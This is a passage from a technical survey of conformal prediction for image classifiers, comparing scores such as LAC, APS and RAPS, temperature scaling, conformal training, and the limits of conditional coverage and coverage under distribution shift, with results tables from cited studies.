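Angelopoulos and colleagues compared these methods in 2020 on nine ImageNet classifiers, all of them convolutional networks that are now old. They applied temperature scaling first. In each of 100 trials they drew 20,000 validation images at random for calibration and another 20,000 for testing, with α = 0.1. They also included a fixed-size rule, which finds the smallest number of top labels that reaches the target on the calibration images and returns that number, or one fewer, for every image. The table gives average set sizes for four of the nine classifiers, with LAC taken from a second run in which the other methods' results hardly changed:

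| Classifier | Coverage of naive sets | Naive | APS | Fixed size | RAPS | LAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 88.9% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.5% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 5.72 | 4.43 | 3.64 |
| Inception | 88.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 | 4.06 |

The naive sets fell slightly short of the 90% coverage target, while the conformal methods were all within about 0.1 percentage points of it. APS corrected the coverage but made the sets even larger. For ResNeXt-101, its sets contained 19.7 labels on average, compared with only 2.42 for a rule that does not adjust for the difficulty of the image.

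The cause is noise in the ordering of unlikely classes. On ImageNet, a typical image has a few plausible labels and hundreds with tiny probabilities, whose order is mostly random. When the true label of a calibration image is among those hundreds, its APS score is close to one. If this happens often enough, the threshold is also close to one, and the prediction set for every new image must contain nearly all of the probability. Suppose the top label has probability 0.90 and the other 999 labels share the remaining 0.10 equally. With a threshold of 0.95, the APS set for that image contains about 500 labels.

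LAC does not have this problem because it does not sum the tail probabilities. A label with probability 0.0001 scores 0.9999 and is left out of the set. RAPS keeps the running total but adds a penalty that grows with the label's rank. At λ = 0.01 and k_reg = 1, the penalty for the label at rank 500 is almost 5.

To produce small sets, the penalty has to be large enough and start early. For ResNet-152 with k_reg = 1, the average set size was 11.2 at λ = 0, 7.0 at 0.001, 3.6 at 0.01 and 2.1 at 0.2, and larger values of λ gave 2.2 or 2.3. With k_reg = 50, the average never fell below 6.9, because the first 50 labels carry no penalty. In the main experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues chose k_reg and λ using another 10,000 images. They set k_reg to k*, the set size that the fixed-size rule needed, and chose whichever of five values of λ gave the smallest sets. These images are not used for calibration,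 so the score is fixed before calibration and the guarantee still holds.

They also proved that RAPS with λ = 1 and k_reg no larger than k* never returns more than the top k* labels. By the definition of k*, enough calibration images have their true label among the first k*, where the RAPS score is at most 1 + k* − k_reg, so the threshold can't exceed that value. The label at rank k* + 1 has a penalty of 1 + k* − k_reg, and adding its probability puts its score above the threshold, which excludes it from the set.

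A cap like this also limits how much a user can learn from a large set. With ResNet-152, APS sets averaged 5.2 labels when the top label was right and 31.7 when the true label ranked fourth to sixth, while LAC sets averaged 1.5 and 3.0. LAC had the smallest sets for every network, but they were only slightly larger for harder images, and LAC's coverage varied far more with set size than that of APS or RAPS.

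RAPS can give larger sets than APS. In a 2026 experiment on CIFAR-100, described below, RAPS sets averaged 8.2 labels at α = 0.05, and APS sets averaged 6.9. At low error rates, coverage depends on images whose true label ranks low, and the penalty on those labels raises the threshold for every image.

### How temperature scaling changes the sets

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found that temperature scaling makes APS and RAPS sets larger, even though it usually improves the probabilities. They tested six combinations of network and dataset, repeating the random splits 100 times with α = 0.1. All six networks were overconfident, so the fitted temperatures were above one. The table shows average set sizes before and after scaling for four of the six. The last column measures uneven coverage under APS as the average distance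 from 90%, in percentage points, for the 5% of classes whose coverage was furthest from that target.

| Classifier and images | Temperature | LAC | APS | RAPS | Class gap, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.3 → 11.1 | 2.7 → 4.3 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.3 → 9.1 | 2.9 → 5.0 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.3 → 6.5 | 3.0 → 4.3 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
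| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Coverage over all images stayed within 0.1 points of the target, as the guarantee implies. As with the naive sets, flatter probabilities mean that more labels are needed to reach a given total. Recalibration lowers the threshold, but evidently not enough to keep the sets small. However, coverage became more even across classes. LAC sets hardly changed in size and showed no consistent trend in their class gaps, which were larger than those of APS (23.1 points for ResNet-152 before scaling).

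In the 2020 experiment, APS produced sets of 10.4 labels for ResNet-152 after temperature scaling. Dabah and Tirer report 6.3 labels for the same architecture without scaling, so scaling probably caused a good part of the gap between APS and its rivals. Even so, 6.3 labels is more than twice what the fixed-size rule needed.

A user can apply one temperature to correct the confidence shown next to the top label and a different one to compute the score. Dabah and Tirer recommend adjusting the second to trade off set size against how even coverage is across classes.

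Whether temperature scaling enlarges or shrinks the prediction sets depends on the classifier. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that the average APS set grew from 2.29 to 2.50 labels after scaling, and attributes the effect on size to whether the fitted temperature softens or sharpens the probabilities. Some recent networks are underconfident and need a temperature below one, so their sets may not grow as Dabah and Tirer found with overconfident networks.

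The effect of temperature scaling on set size also depends on the score. SAPS, which Huang, Xi and colleagues proposed in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023), keeps only the top label's probability and replaces the others with a fixed step per rank, which removes the noisy tail. Its sets were smallest at a temperature of 1.3, which also gave the lowest expected calibration error. This makes sense because temperature scaling is meant to correct the top label's probability.

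### Training the classifier for small sets

Conformal training changes the classifier itself so that it produces small sets, whereas the methods so far take the classifier as given. Stutz and colleagues introduced it in 2021 with ConfTr, which simulates calibration on small batches during training and penalizes large sets. After training, the user calibrates on held-out images as usual, so the coverage guarantee does not depend on whether the training worked.

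The difficulty is that set size is a count. It equals the number of labels with s(x, y) ≤ q, and it stays constant under small changes to the network until a label crosses the threshold, when it jumps by one. Gradient descent can't use such a function. ConfTr therefore replaces each label's yes or no with a smooth value between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + exp(−(q − s(x, y)) / t))

The sum of these values over all labels is the soft set size, and t controls the smoothing. (Attackers can use the same quantity, with the image as the thing to adjust.)

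Jia, Shi and colleagues, in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2026), object that the soft size can be far from the real one. Suppose there are 100 labels and t = 0.1, and one label scores 0.2 below the threshold while the other 99 score 0.2 above it. The real set has one label, but the soft size is 12.7, because that label counts as 0.88 and each of the others as 0.12. When Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the soft size stayed well above the real size throughout training.

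A gap alone does not make an objective bad, because adding a constant to an objective leaves its gradients unchanged. ConfTr sometimes performed worse than standard training, which is stronger evidence against its objective. With LAC on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, a ResNet trained with ConfTr had an average set size of 3.98, compared with 3.39 under standard training.

Their alternative is simple. They multiply the usual training loss, −log p(Y), by the rank of the true label Y:

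loss = o(X, Y) · (−log p(Y))

An image whose true label ranks fifth counts five times as much as one with the same probability for the true label but a rank of one. The network treats the rank as a fixed weight, so nothing needs smoothing. The averages below are for α = 0.1 with LAC as the score, and CUT is an earlier conformal training method by Einbinder and colleagues:

| Network and images | Usual training | CUT | ConfTr | Rank-weighted |
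|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 3.98 | 2.68 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.59 | 2.07 | 2.19 | 2.04 |
| ResNet, iNaturalist | 98.7 | 73.2 | 76.3 | 69.1 |

Jia and colleagues report prediction sets that were, on average over twelve comparisons, 21.4% smaller than those of the best alternative in each. Much of this reduction comes from Caltech-101, a small collection of object photographs, where the sets were 24% to 72% smaller. Over the eight comparisons on the other two datasets, iNaturalist and CIFAR-100, the average reduction was 6%, and in one of them the sets were 7% larger. On both of these datasets, CUT already provided most of the improvement over usual training.

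The theory supports the method less than the paper's title suggests. The central theorem bounds the expected set size by the expected rank of the true label plus K(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)). For K = 100 labels and α = 0.1, the second term is at least 90, while a set can't have more than 100 labels. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this slack may be large and point out that training can't change it. A bound this loose doesn't show that lowering the rank lowers the set size, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

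### What the softmax leaves out

Other researchers keep the classifier fixed but question whether scores should be based on its probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, the logits 13, 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as the earlier logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the overall level of the logits indicates how closely an image resembles the training data, LAC, APS and RAPS lose that information because they use only the probabilities.

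Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue that it is informative. They measure the level by the free energy, a quantity borrowed from physics. With its temperature parameter set to one, it is

F(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For the two sets of toy logits, −F is 3.4 and 13.4. A ResNet-56 classified two CIFAR-100 images with almost equal softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.998, but −F was 32.5 for the first and 14.1 for the second. The top label was right for the first image, while the true label of the second ranked 27th.

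Their method multiplies an existing score by a positive factor G(x) that grows with −F:

s_energy(x, y) = s(x, y) · G(x), where G(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(−βF(x)))

β sets the shape of the factor G(x). Multiplying all of an image's scores by G(x) is equivalent to giving the image its own threshold, q̂/G(x). For large values of −F, the factor nearly equals −F, so in the example the second image's threshold would be about 2.3 times the first image's, and its prediction set could include more labels. Because G is a fixed function of the image, the scores remain exchangeable and the guarantee holds.

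On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56, averaged over 10 trials, the change in set size depended strongly on the error rate:

| Score | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.9 → 6.5 | 13.3 → 11.5 |
| RAPS | 3.13 → 3.13 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 16.4 → 11.3 |
| SAPS | 2.87 → 2.87 | 7.5 → 5.9 | 15.1 → 10.7 |

Using the energy brought no improvement at the usual 10% error rate. It helped at lower error rates, where more of the coverage has to come from images that the network gets badly wrong. The theoretical argument is weaker than these results. Akhavan Attar and colleagues interpret F as a measure of how probable the image is under a density that the network implies. But ordinary training depends only on the softmax, so the objective does not directly force that density to resemble the real distribution of images.

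Karimi and Samavi (2024), in *Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, also start from the logits. They set negative logits to zero, treat each resulting value as evidence for its label, and define the network's uncertainty as K / (K + total evidence). The toy logits add up to 6, so the uncertainty is 4/10. Adding 10 to each logit raises the total to 46 and lowers the uncertainty to 4/50. Their score combines this uncertainty with the resulting label probabilities and, like the energy method, can distinguish two images with identical softmax outputs. They report smaller sets than three existing methods.

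### Current vision models and models that link images to text

Most of the experiments above used convolutional networks trained on one labelled dataset. Many users now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 17 such models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. They kept each network fixed, trained one linear layer on top, and applied LAC, APS and RAPS on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

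More accurate models gave smaller sets with every score. LAC's sets were the smallest, RAPS's were nearly as small, and APS's were clearly larger. APS had the most even coverage across classes, almost regardless of the model's accuracy, while LAC's coverage became less even on the harder datasets as accuracy rose. Calibrating the probabilities beforehand enlarged the sets of APS and RAPS but usually made coverage more even, in line with Dabah and Tirer's results on older networks. LAC also consistently gave the smallest sets in the 2025 work on aerial images, across three classifiers.

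A vision-language model such as CLIP can also classify without labelled training images, by comparing the image with a text for each label. The inner products of the image vector with the text vectors, divided by a small constant, serve as the logits. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, used four versions of CLIP in this way on nine datasets, with 1,000 calibration images, ten random splits and α = 0.1. For the largest version, ViT-L/14, averaging their results over the nine datasets gives:

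| Score | Mean set size | Coverage of the worst-covered class |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 3.4 | 20% |
| RAPS | 3.9 | 37% |
| Rank alone (fixed size) | 4.7 | 27% |
| APS | 4.7 | 40% |

LAC usually gives the smallest average sets on current models as well. APS gives the most even coverage across classes, and RAPS offers most of that evenness with sets closer in size to LAC's. RAPS gave smaller sets than LAC on two datasets where CLIP is inaccurate, on textures with all four versions of CLIP and on aircraft types with three of them. LAC is optimal only for true probabilities, and CLIP's accuracy on these datasets was between 17% and 53%.

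Small sets can cover some classes poorly, as happened with the pet breeds. ViT-L/14 had an accuracy of 93.5%, so the top label alone was more than enough for 90% coverage. LAC sets averaged 0.95 labels, so some were empty, and for the worst-covered breed they contained the correct label only 24% of the time. APS sets averaged 1.33 labels and contained the correct label at least 92% of the time for every breed. Overall coverage was therefore also at least 92%, above the 90% target, so part of APS's advantage here comes from returning more labels than the guarantee required.

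Fuchs and colleagues focused mainly on localized conformal prediction, which leaves the scores unchanged but gives each test image its own threshold by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble it. Using the inner product of two image vectors as the weight mostly failed to shrink the sets and often enlarged them. A steeper function of the inner product, which gives distant images much less weight, did better. On textures with the ViT-B/16 version, it reduced the average LAC set from 15.8 to 14.6 labels. Most gains were about this size or smaller, and coverage across classes hardly changed. They tuned the function on the calibration images, which strictly speaking breaks the rule that everything about the score must be fixed before calibration, but tuning only two numbers on 1,000 images can do little harm.

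*DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP's image vectors instead of class probabilities. It first learns from labelled images which directions in the vector space matter for the task, then computes two scores for each label y. The first is the rank, by distance, of the nearest labelled neighbour with label y. If an image's neighbours, in order of distance, are cat, cat, dog, cat and fox, then cat scores 1, dog 3 and fox 5, and a threshold of 3 admits cat and dog. The second score measures how close the nearest neighbour with label y is, compared with the rest of the neighbourhood. DANCE returns the labels that meet the thresholds for both scores. It splits the error rate α between the two thresholds, as targeted full conformal prediction does between its two steps.

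They compared DANCE with APS and RAPS on 11 datasets. The adapted classifier in the table uses the same learned vector space as DANCE, while the zero-shot one relies on text descriptions and an adjustment to the calibration images. The numbers are averages for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP:

| Method | Accuracy | Size at α = 0.1 | Coverage at α = 0.1 | Size at α = 0.05 | Coverage at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
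| DANCE | 85.6% | 2.49 | 93.0% | 4.96 | 96.3% |
| APS, adapted classifier | 85.6% | 2.23 | 90.4% | 5.28 | 95.2% |
| RAPS, adapted classifier | 85.6% | 2.21 | 90.4% | 5.29 | 95.2% |
| RAPS, zero-shot classifier | 72.0% | 5.29 | 90.3% | 8.10 | 95.3% |

Adapting the classifier to the task reduced the average RAPS set from 5.29 to 2.21 labels at α = 0.1. Changing the score on the adapted classifier made much less difference to set size. APS and RAPS gave almost the same results here because the RAPS penalty was only 0.001 per rank. At α = 0.05, DANCE had smaller sets than either despite higher coverage, and its coverage was more even across classes.

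The comparison leaves out LAC, the score most likely to have given smaller sets. Feng and colleagues also reused the calibration images as the pool of neighbours, which their proof does not allow. They report that a version with separate images performed almost the same but needed more labelled data.

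## What the guarantee does not promise: single images, classes and changed data

The coverage guarantee is an average over images, so it can hold even if the prediction sets often miss the true label on some kinds of image. Suppose a wildlife camera takes 90% of its photographs by day and 10% by night. If the sets contain the true label for 95% of the daytime images and 45% of the night-time ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. But someone who uses the night-time images to study nocturnal animals gets sets that miss the true label 55% of the time.

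There are three stricter requirements:

- Coverage for each group: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every group G on a list, such as day and night.
- Coverage for each class: P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.
- Coverage for each image: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every image x.

Statisticians call coverage for each image or each class conditional coverage, and the average in the basic guarantee marginal coverage. Coverage for each image implies coverage for every group of images chosen without using their labels, but not for every class. For example, if each of several blurred dog photographs has a 90% chance of showing a husky and a 10% chance of showing a malamute, the set {husky} contains the true label with 90% probability for every photograph, but never when the dog is a malamute.

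### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every image

Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, building on a result of Lei and Wasserman, that a coverage guarantee for each image is useless unless it assumes something about the distribution of the data. A method whose coverage is at least 1 − α for practically every image, under every possible distribution, must include each label in its set with probability at least 1 − α, unless the image is common enough to recur in the data. Its sets therefore have at least (1 − α)K labels on average, which is 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at α = 0.1. A method that ignores the image and returns all the labels with 90% probability, and none otherwise, has the same guarantee and the same average set size.

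The proof compares two distributions that produce almost the same data. In a simplified version, take an image x with a tiny probability π, some label such as weasel, and n labelled images for training and calibration. The second distribution is identical to the first, except that x always shows a weasel. The labelled data can differ only if x is among the n images, which has a probability of at most nπ. Under the second distribution, the set for x must include weasel with probability at least 1 − α, because weasel is the true label. Under the first distribution, it must then include weasel with probability at least 1 − α − nπ. With a million labelled images and π = 10⁻¹², nπ is one in a million. The same argument works for every other label. (Vovk's proof uses a small region of images in place of x, so that it also works when every single image has probability zero.)

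The theorem doesn't rule out good coverage for every image. APS would have exactly 90% coverage for each image if the classifier's probabilities were the true ones. But nobody can prove such coverage for a real classifier without assumptions about the data. If similar images have similar label probabilities, coverage for each image can approach the target as the amount of labelled data grows. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, also describes local validity, an intermediate notion from Lei and Wasserman that is achievable with finite data.

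Coverage for each image may not be the right aim for clear photographs. If an image has only one possible label, a given set either contains it or doesn't, so coverage of at least 90% for every such image requires the sets to always contain the right label. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exactly 90% coverage would be stranger still, since a perfect classifier would have to leave out the right label at random 10% of the time. They conclude that coverage for each image is the wrong goal for realistic amounts of data.

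Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examined the weaker requirement of at least 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the images. Lowering the error rate from α to αδ trivially meets this requirement, because even if all the errors fall in one group of share δ, that group's error rate is αδ/δ = α. For α = δ = 0.1, this means 99% marginal coverage, which makes the sets much larger. In the experiments of Akhavan Attar and colleagues with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average RAPS set grew from 1.8 labels at α = 0.1 to 37.0 at α = 0.01.

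Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this trivial solution. Their theorem concerns numerical predictions, where interval length plays the role of set size. The requirement is so hard to meet with small sets because it includes arbitrary collections of unrelated images, which no user would care about. Coverage is much easier to guarantee for a short list of groups fixed in advance, because one can calibrate separately in each.

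Between these extremes, how large the prediction sets must be depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. If it is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled images, the guarantee requires sets as large as it does for arbitrary groups. A natural choice of group is all images within some distance of a given image. In a space with d dimensions, these groups have a VC dimension of d + 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so with fewer than about 75,000 labelled images, groups based on pixel distance are no better than arbitrary ones. Describing each image by 512 numbers removes this obstacle. But the proof that the sets stay close to the best possible size requires a VC dimension well below δn/(log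 n)², which for δ = 0.1 means well over a million labelled images.

### Checking coverage by set size and by difficulty

Although coverage for each image can't be guaranteed, there are ways to detect its absence. If a method had exactly 90% coverage for every image, it would also have 90% coverage among the images that get one label, among those that get two or three, and so on. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore sort the test images by the size of their prediction sets and measure coverage in each group. The table shows their results for a ResNet-152 on 20,000 ImageNet images, with α = 0.1 and a RAPS penalty that starts after the fifth label:

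| Labels in the set | APS: images | APS: coverage | RAPS, λ = 0.1: images | RAPS, λ = 0.1: coverage | RAPS, λ = 1: images | RAPS, λ = 1: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 11,627 | 88% | 10,476 | 92% | 10,027 | 93% |
| 2–3 | 3,687 | 91% | 3,845 | 93% | 3,922 | 94% |
| 4–6 | 1,239 | 91% | 4,221 | 89% | 6,051 | 83% |
| 7–10 | 688 | 93% | 1,436 | 71% | 0 | – |
| 11–100 | 2,207 | 94% | 22 | 59% | 0 | – |
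| 101–1,000 | 552 | 97% | 0 | – | 0 | – |

APS covers hard images more often than the target rate and easy ones slightly less often. A heavy penalty has the opposite effect, because hard images can't get more than five labels and the threshold must be set to cover easy images too often to compensate. With a light penalty of 0.001, coverage was within 3 percentage points of the target in every group.

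Angelopoulos and colleagues summarize such a table by the largest deviation from the target in any group, which they call the size-stratified coverage violation. When they chose the RAPS penalty to minimize it, the violation ranged from 2.4 to 5.9 points across nine classifiers, compared with 4.7 to 8.8 for APS.

The number can be misleading. In the table it is 7 points both for APS and for RAPS with λ = 1, but APS covers a group of 552 images too often, while RAPS covers a group of 6,051 too rarely. With λ = 0.1 it is 31 points, but that figure comes from 22 images, 13 of which had their true label in the set. Passing the test also doesn't show that a rule adapts to the image. A rule that returns the same number of labels for every image puts them all in a single group with 90% coverage, so it passes perfectly.

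In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) encountered the problem of small groups when classifying abdominal CT images of 11 organs. Their classifier was right for 93.2% of the images, so the top label alone was enough for 90% coverage. When they tuned RAPS for small sets, only 10 of 17,778 test images got more than one label, and six of those ten sets contained the true organ. Octadion and colleagues treat this 60% coverage as a serious safety gap, but ten images are weak evidence for that.

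To fix this, they choose the penalty that minimizes the worst deviation across size groups. With that penalty, 1,244 sets had several labels and coverage was at least 94% in every size group, while the average set still had only 1.09 labels. But overall coverage also rose to 95.7%, so part of the improvement came from exceeding the target. In their further tests, the best penalty by this criterion was always zero, which turns RAPS back into APS. They describe the method as a heuristic with no guarantee for individual groups.

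Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction Through Input Transformations*, criticize the size-based measure for its unequal groups. Small groups give unreliable estimates, and a group that contains most of the images is close to the target almost automatically. Sorting by the rank of the true label doesn't help, because an accurate classifier ranks it first for most images. They instead add random noise to an image several times and compare the classifier's outputs with the original one. The less the output changes, the easier they consider the image. They then sort 20,000 ImageNet test images by this measure and divide them into 50 groups of 400. The table gives the deviation from the target in the worst group, in percentage points, as an average over nine classifiers:

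| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| RAPS | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| SAPS | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| APS | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| LAC, one threshold per difficulty group | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| SAPS, one threshold per difficulty group | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Coverage can't exceed a 90% target by more than 10 points, so LAC's deviation of 30.4 points must be a shortfall. LAC did worse with some of the most accurate classifiers. Its worst deviation was 19.2 points with a ResNet-18, which classified 69.9% of the images correctly, and 46.3 points with the Vision Transformer ViT-L/16, which classified 88.2% correctly. With ViT-L/16, the sets for one group of 400 images contained the true label less than half the time. A likely reason is that LAC can reach 90% coverage overall with little more than the top label from such an accurate classifier, without adding labels for the hard images.

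The last two rows show Jang and Lee's method, which divides the calibration images by difficulty and sets a threshold for each group. The coverage guarantee holds within every group if the thresholds are set using different images from those that define the groups. The results are about as good as they could be, since even if the true coverage were exactly 90% in all 50 groups, chance would typically put the worst group's measured coverage about 3.7 points off. The sets were larger than LAC's but similar in size to those of RAPS and SAPS. However, the comparison favours the new method because Jang and Lee use the same measure of difficulty to calibrate and evaluate it. The method also requires the classifier to process several noisy copies of every new image.

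### A threshold for each class

Coverage for each class is easier to guarantee than coverage for each image, provided there are enough labelled images of every class. The method, which Vovk calls label-conditional, computes a separate threshold for each label. If n_y calibration images have label y, then q̂_y is the ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores, and the prediction set is

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂_y}

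The argument about ranks applies within each class, so each has coverage of at least 1 − α.

Vovk demonstrated this with a spam filter at a target error rate of 5%. With one threshold for both classes, the sets missed the true label for 3.64% of the legitimate messages and 9.06% of the spam, averaged over eight runs. With a separate threshold for each class, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%. The share of messages that got both labels rose from 0.4% to 1.2%.

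Another advantage of class thresholds is that the proof doesn't use class frequencies. If foxes become twice as common after calibration but still look the same, the guarantee for each class still holds.

But the method needs many calibration images per class. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine has an infinite threshold, so its label is in every prediction set. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. A random sample of 10,000 of these images has ten per class on average, but about 310 classes will have fewer than nine, so every prediction set will contain at least those 310 or so labels.

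Calibrating on all 50,000 images makes the thresholds finite but still imprecise. With 50 images per class, the coverage of a class has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, and about 18 of the 1,000 classes should have true coverage below 80%. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples, so ImageNet would need about 100,000 calibration images.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023). Their method, clustered conformal prediction, pools classes whose scores have similar distributions and sets one threshold per cluster:

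1. Split the calibration images into two parts.
2. Use the first part to describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, and group classes with similar quantiles by k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Use the second part to compute a threshold for each cluster from the scores of all its classes.
4. Use the ordinary threshold for classes too rare to assign to a cluster.

A breed of dog and a type of boat can be in the same cluster, and so share a threshold, if the classifier finds them about equally hard. Coverage is at least 1 − α for each cluster and at least 1 − α − ε for each class in it, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. For example, with a target of 90%, each class has at least 87% coverage if the share of scores below any threshold differs by at most 3 percentage points between any two classes. The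 user doesn't know ε and can only estimate it from the same scarce data.

Clustering does little for classes with only one or two labelled images, which are common in collections of plants and animals. Akhavan Attar and colleagues note that networks trained on such unbalanced data are less confident about rare classes, so standard scores tend to leave them out of the sets. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon addressed this in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), using two collections with 1,081 and 8,142 classes. One of their methods divides each label's probability by the frequency of its class. Suppose a classifier gives 0.60 to a common daisy that makes up 10% of the data, and 0.05 to a rare orchid that makes up 0.1%. The ratios are 6 and 50, so the orchid enters the set first. This improves coverage averaged equally over classes, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular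 class.

They also propose setting each class's threshold between the ordinary one and the class's own. This threshold is never lower than the smaller of the two, so the resulting set can miss the true label only if the ordinary set or the class-wise set also misses it. The overall error rate is therefore at most 2α. By shifting the thresholds toward the class-wise ones, the user can move gradually from small sets to even coverage.

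Separate calibration also works for groups that depend on the image, such as photographs taken by day and by night, as long as the user knows the group of each new image. When groups overlap, there is a more general condition, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) attributes to Deng and colleagues and to Gibbs and colleagues. It requires that

E[h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

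for certain functions h, where 1{…} is one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. If h is one inside a group and zero outside, the equation means that coverage in the group is exactly 1 − α. Other choices of h can give gradually more weight to darker images, for example. The functions have to come from a limited class, because if the equation held for every h, it would amount to coverage for each image and run into the impossibility theorem. In *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024), Vovk considers finite-sample results of this kind mathematically less satisfying than those for unlimited data, but promising for practical use.

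### New images from a different source

If the new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images, even the average guarantee fails. Coverage can drop even on ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of ImageNet. For the network VGG-16, a fixed-size rule calibrated on ImageNet at α = 0.1 returns the five most probable labels. According to accuracies reported by Angelopoulos and colleagues, these labels include the true one for 90.4% of the ImageNet images but only 81.7% of the ImageNet-V2 images. Across their nine classifiers, top-five coverage fell by 6.4 to 10.2 percentage points.

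The simplest remedy is to calibrate again on images from the new source. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet-V2 images for this and tested on the other 5,000. Coverage returned to about 90% for all nine networks without retraining, but the sets grew because the classifiers were less accurate on these images. The average RAPS set for ResNeXt-101 grew from 2.00 labels on ImageNet to 6.18, and the average fixed-size set for VGG-16 grew from 4.75 to 15.1.

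Recalibration requires new labels. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that unlabelled images can be enough if only the mix of images has changed. Covariate shift means that the distribution of X differs between calibration and use, while the probability of each label for a given image stays the same. Let w(x) be the ratio of the new density of image x to the old one. Each calibration image gets the weight

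p_i(x) = w(X_i) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))

and the threshold for the new image x is the smallest calibration score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α. If no score qualifies, the threshold is infinite. When nothing has changed, every weight is 1/(n + 1) and the method is the same as the ordinary one.

Suppose 80% of the calibration images are from daytime and 20% from night-time, and the sets cover 95% of the daytime images and 70% of the night-time ones, for an average of 90%. If the camera now takes half its photographs at night, coverage falls to 82.5%. The weights before normalization are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for daytime images and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night-time ones. Using them raises the threshold enough to bring coverage on the new mix to at least 90%. Coverage can still be lower for night-time images than for daytime ones, because this guarantee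 also applies only to the average.

The proof assumes that w is known exactly, but in practice one estimates it by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration images from new ones. If this classifier gives x a probability c(x) of being new, then w(x) is proportional to c(x)/(1 − c(x)). This can fail with photographs, because a network may separate the two sources almost perfectly by an irrelevant detail such as image compression. A few calibration images then get nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how many unweighted images the weighted ones are equivalent to. In the camera example, 1,000 calibration images are equivalent to 640 unweighted ones. If ten images shared almost all the weight roughly equally, the 1,000 would be equivalent to only about ten.

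The same four statisticians later bounded the loss of coverage for any kind of change, in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023). The user assigns each calibration example a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, for example a larger one for more recent images. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ_i w̃_i · d_i, where w̃_i = w_i / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the data and the joint distribution after swapping calibration example i with the new example. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For exchangeable data, every d_i is zero and the bound is the usual guarantee. For independent examples, d_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the two examples' distributions.

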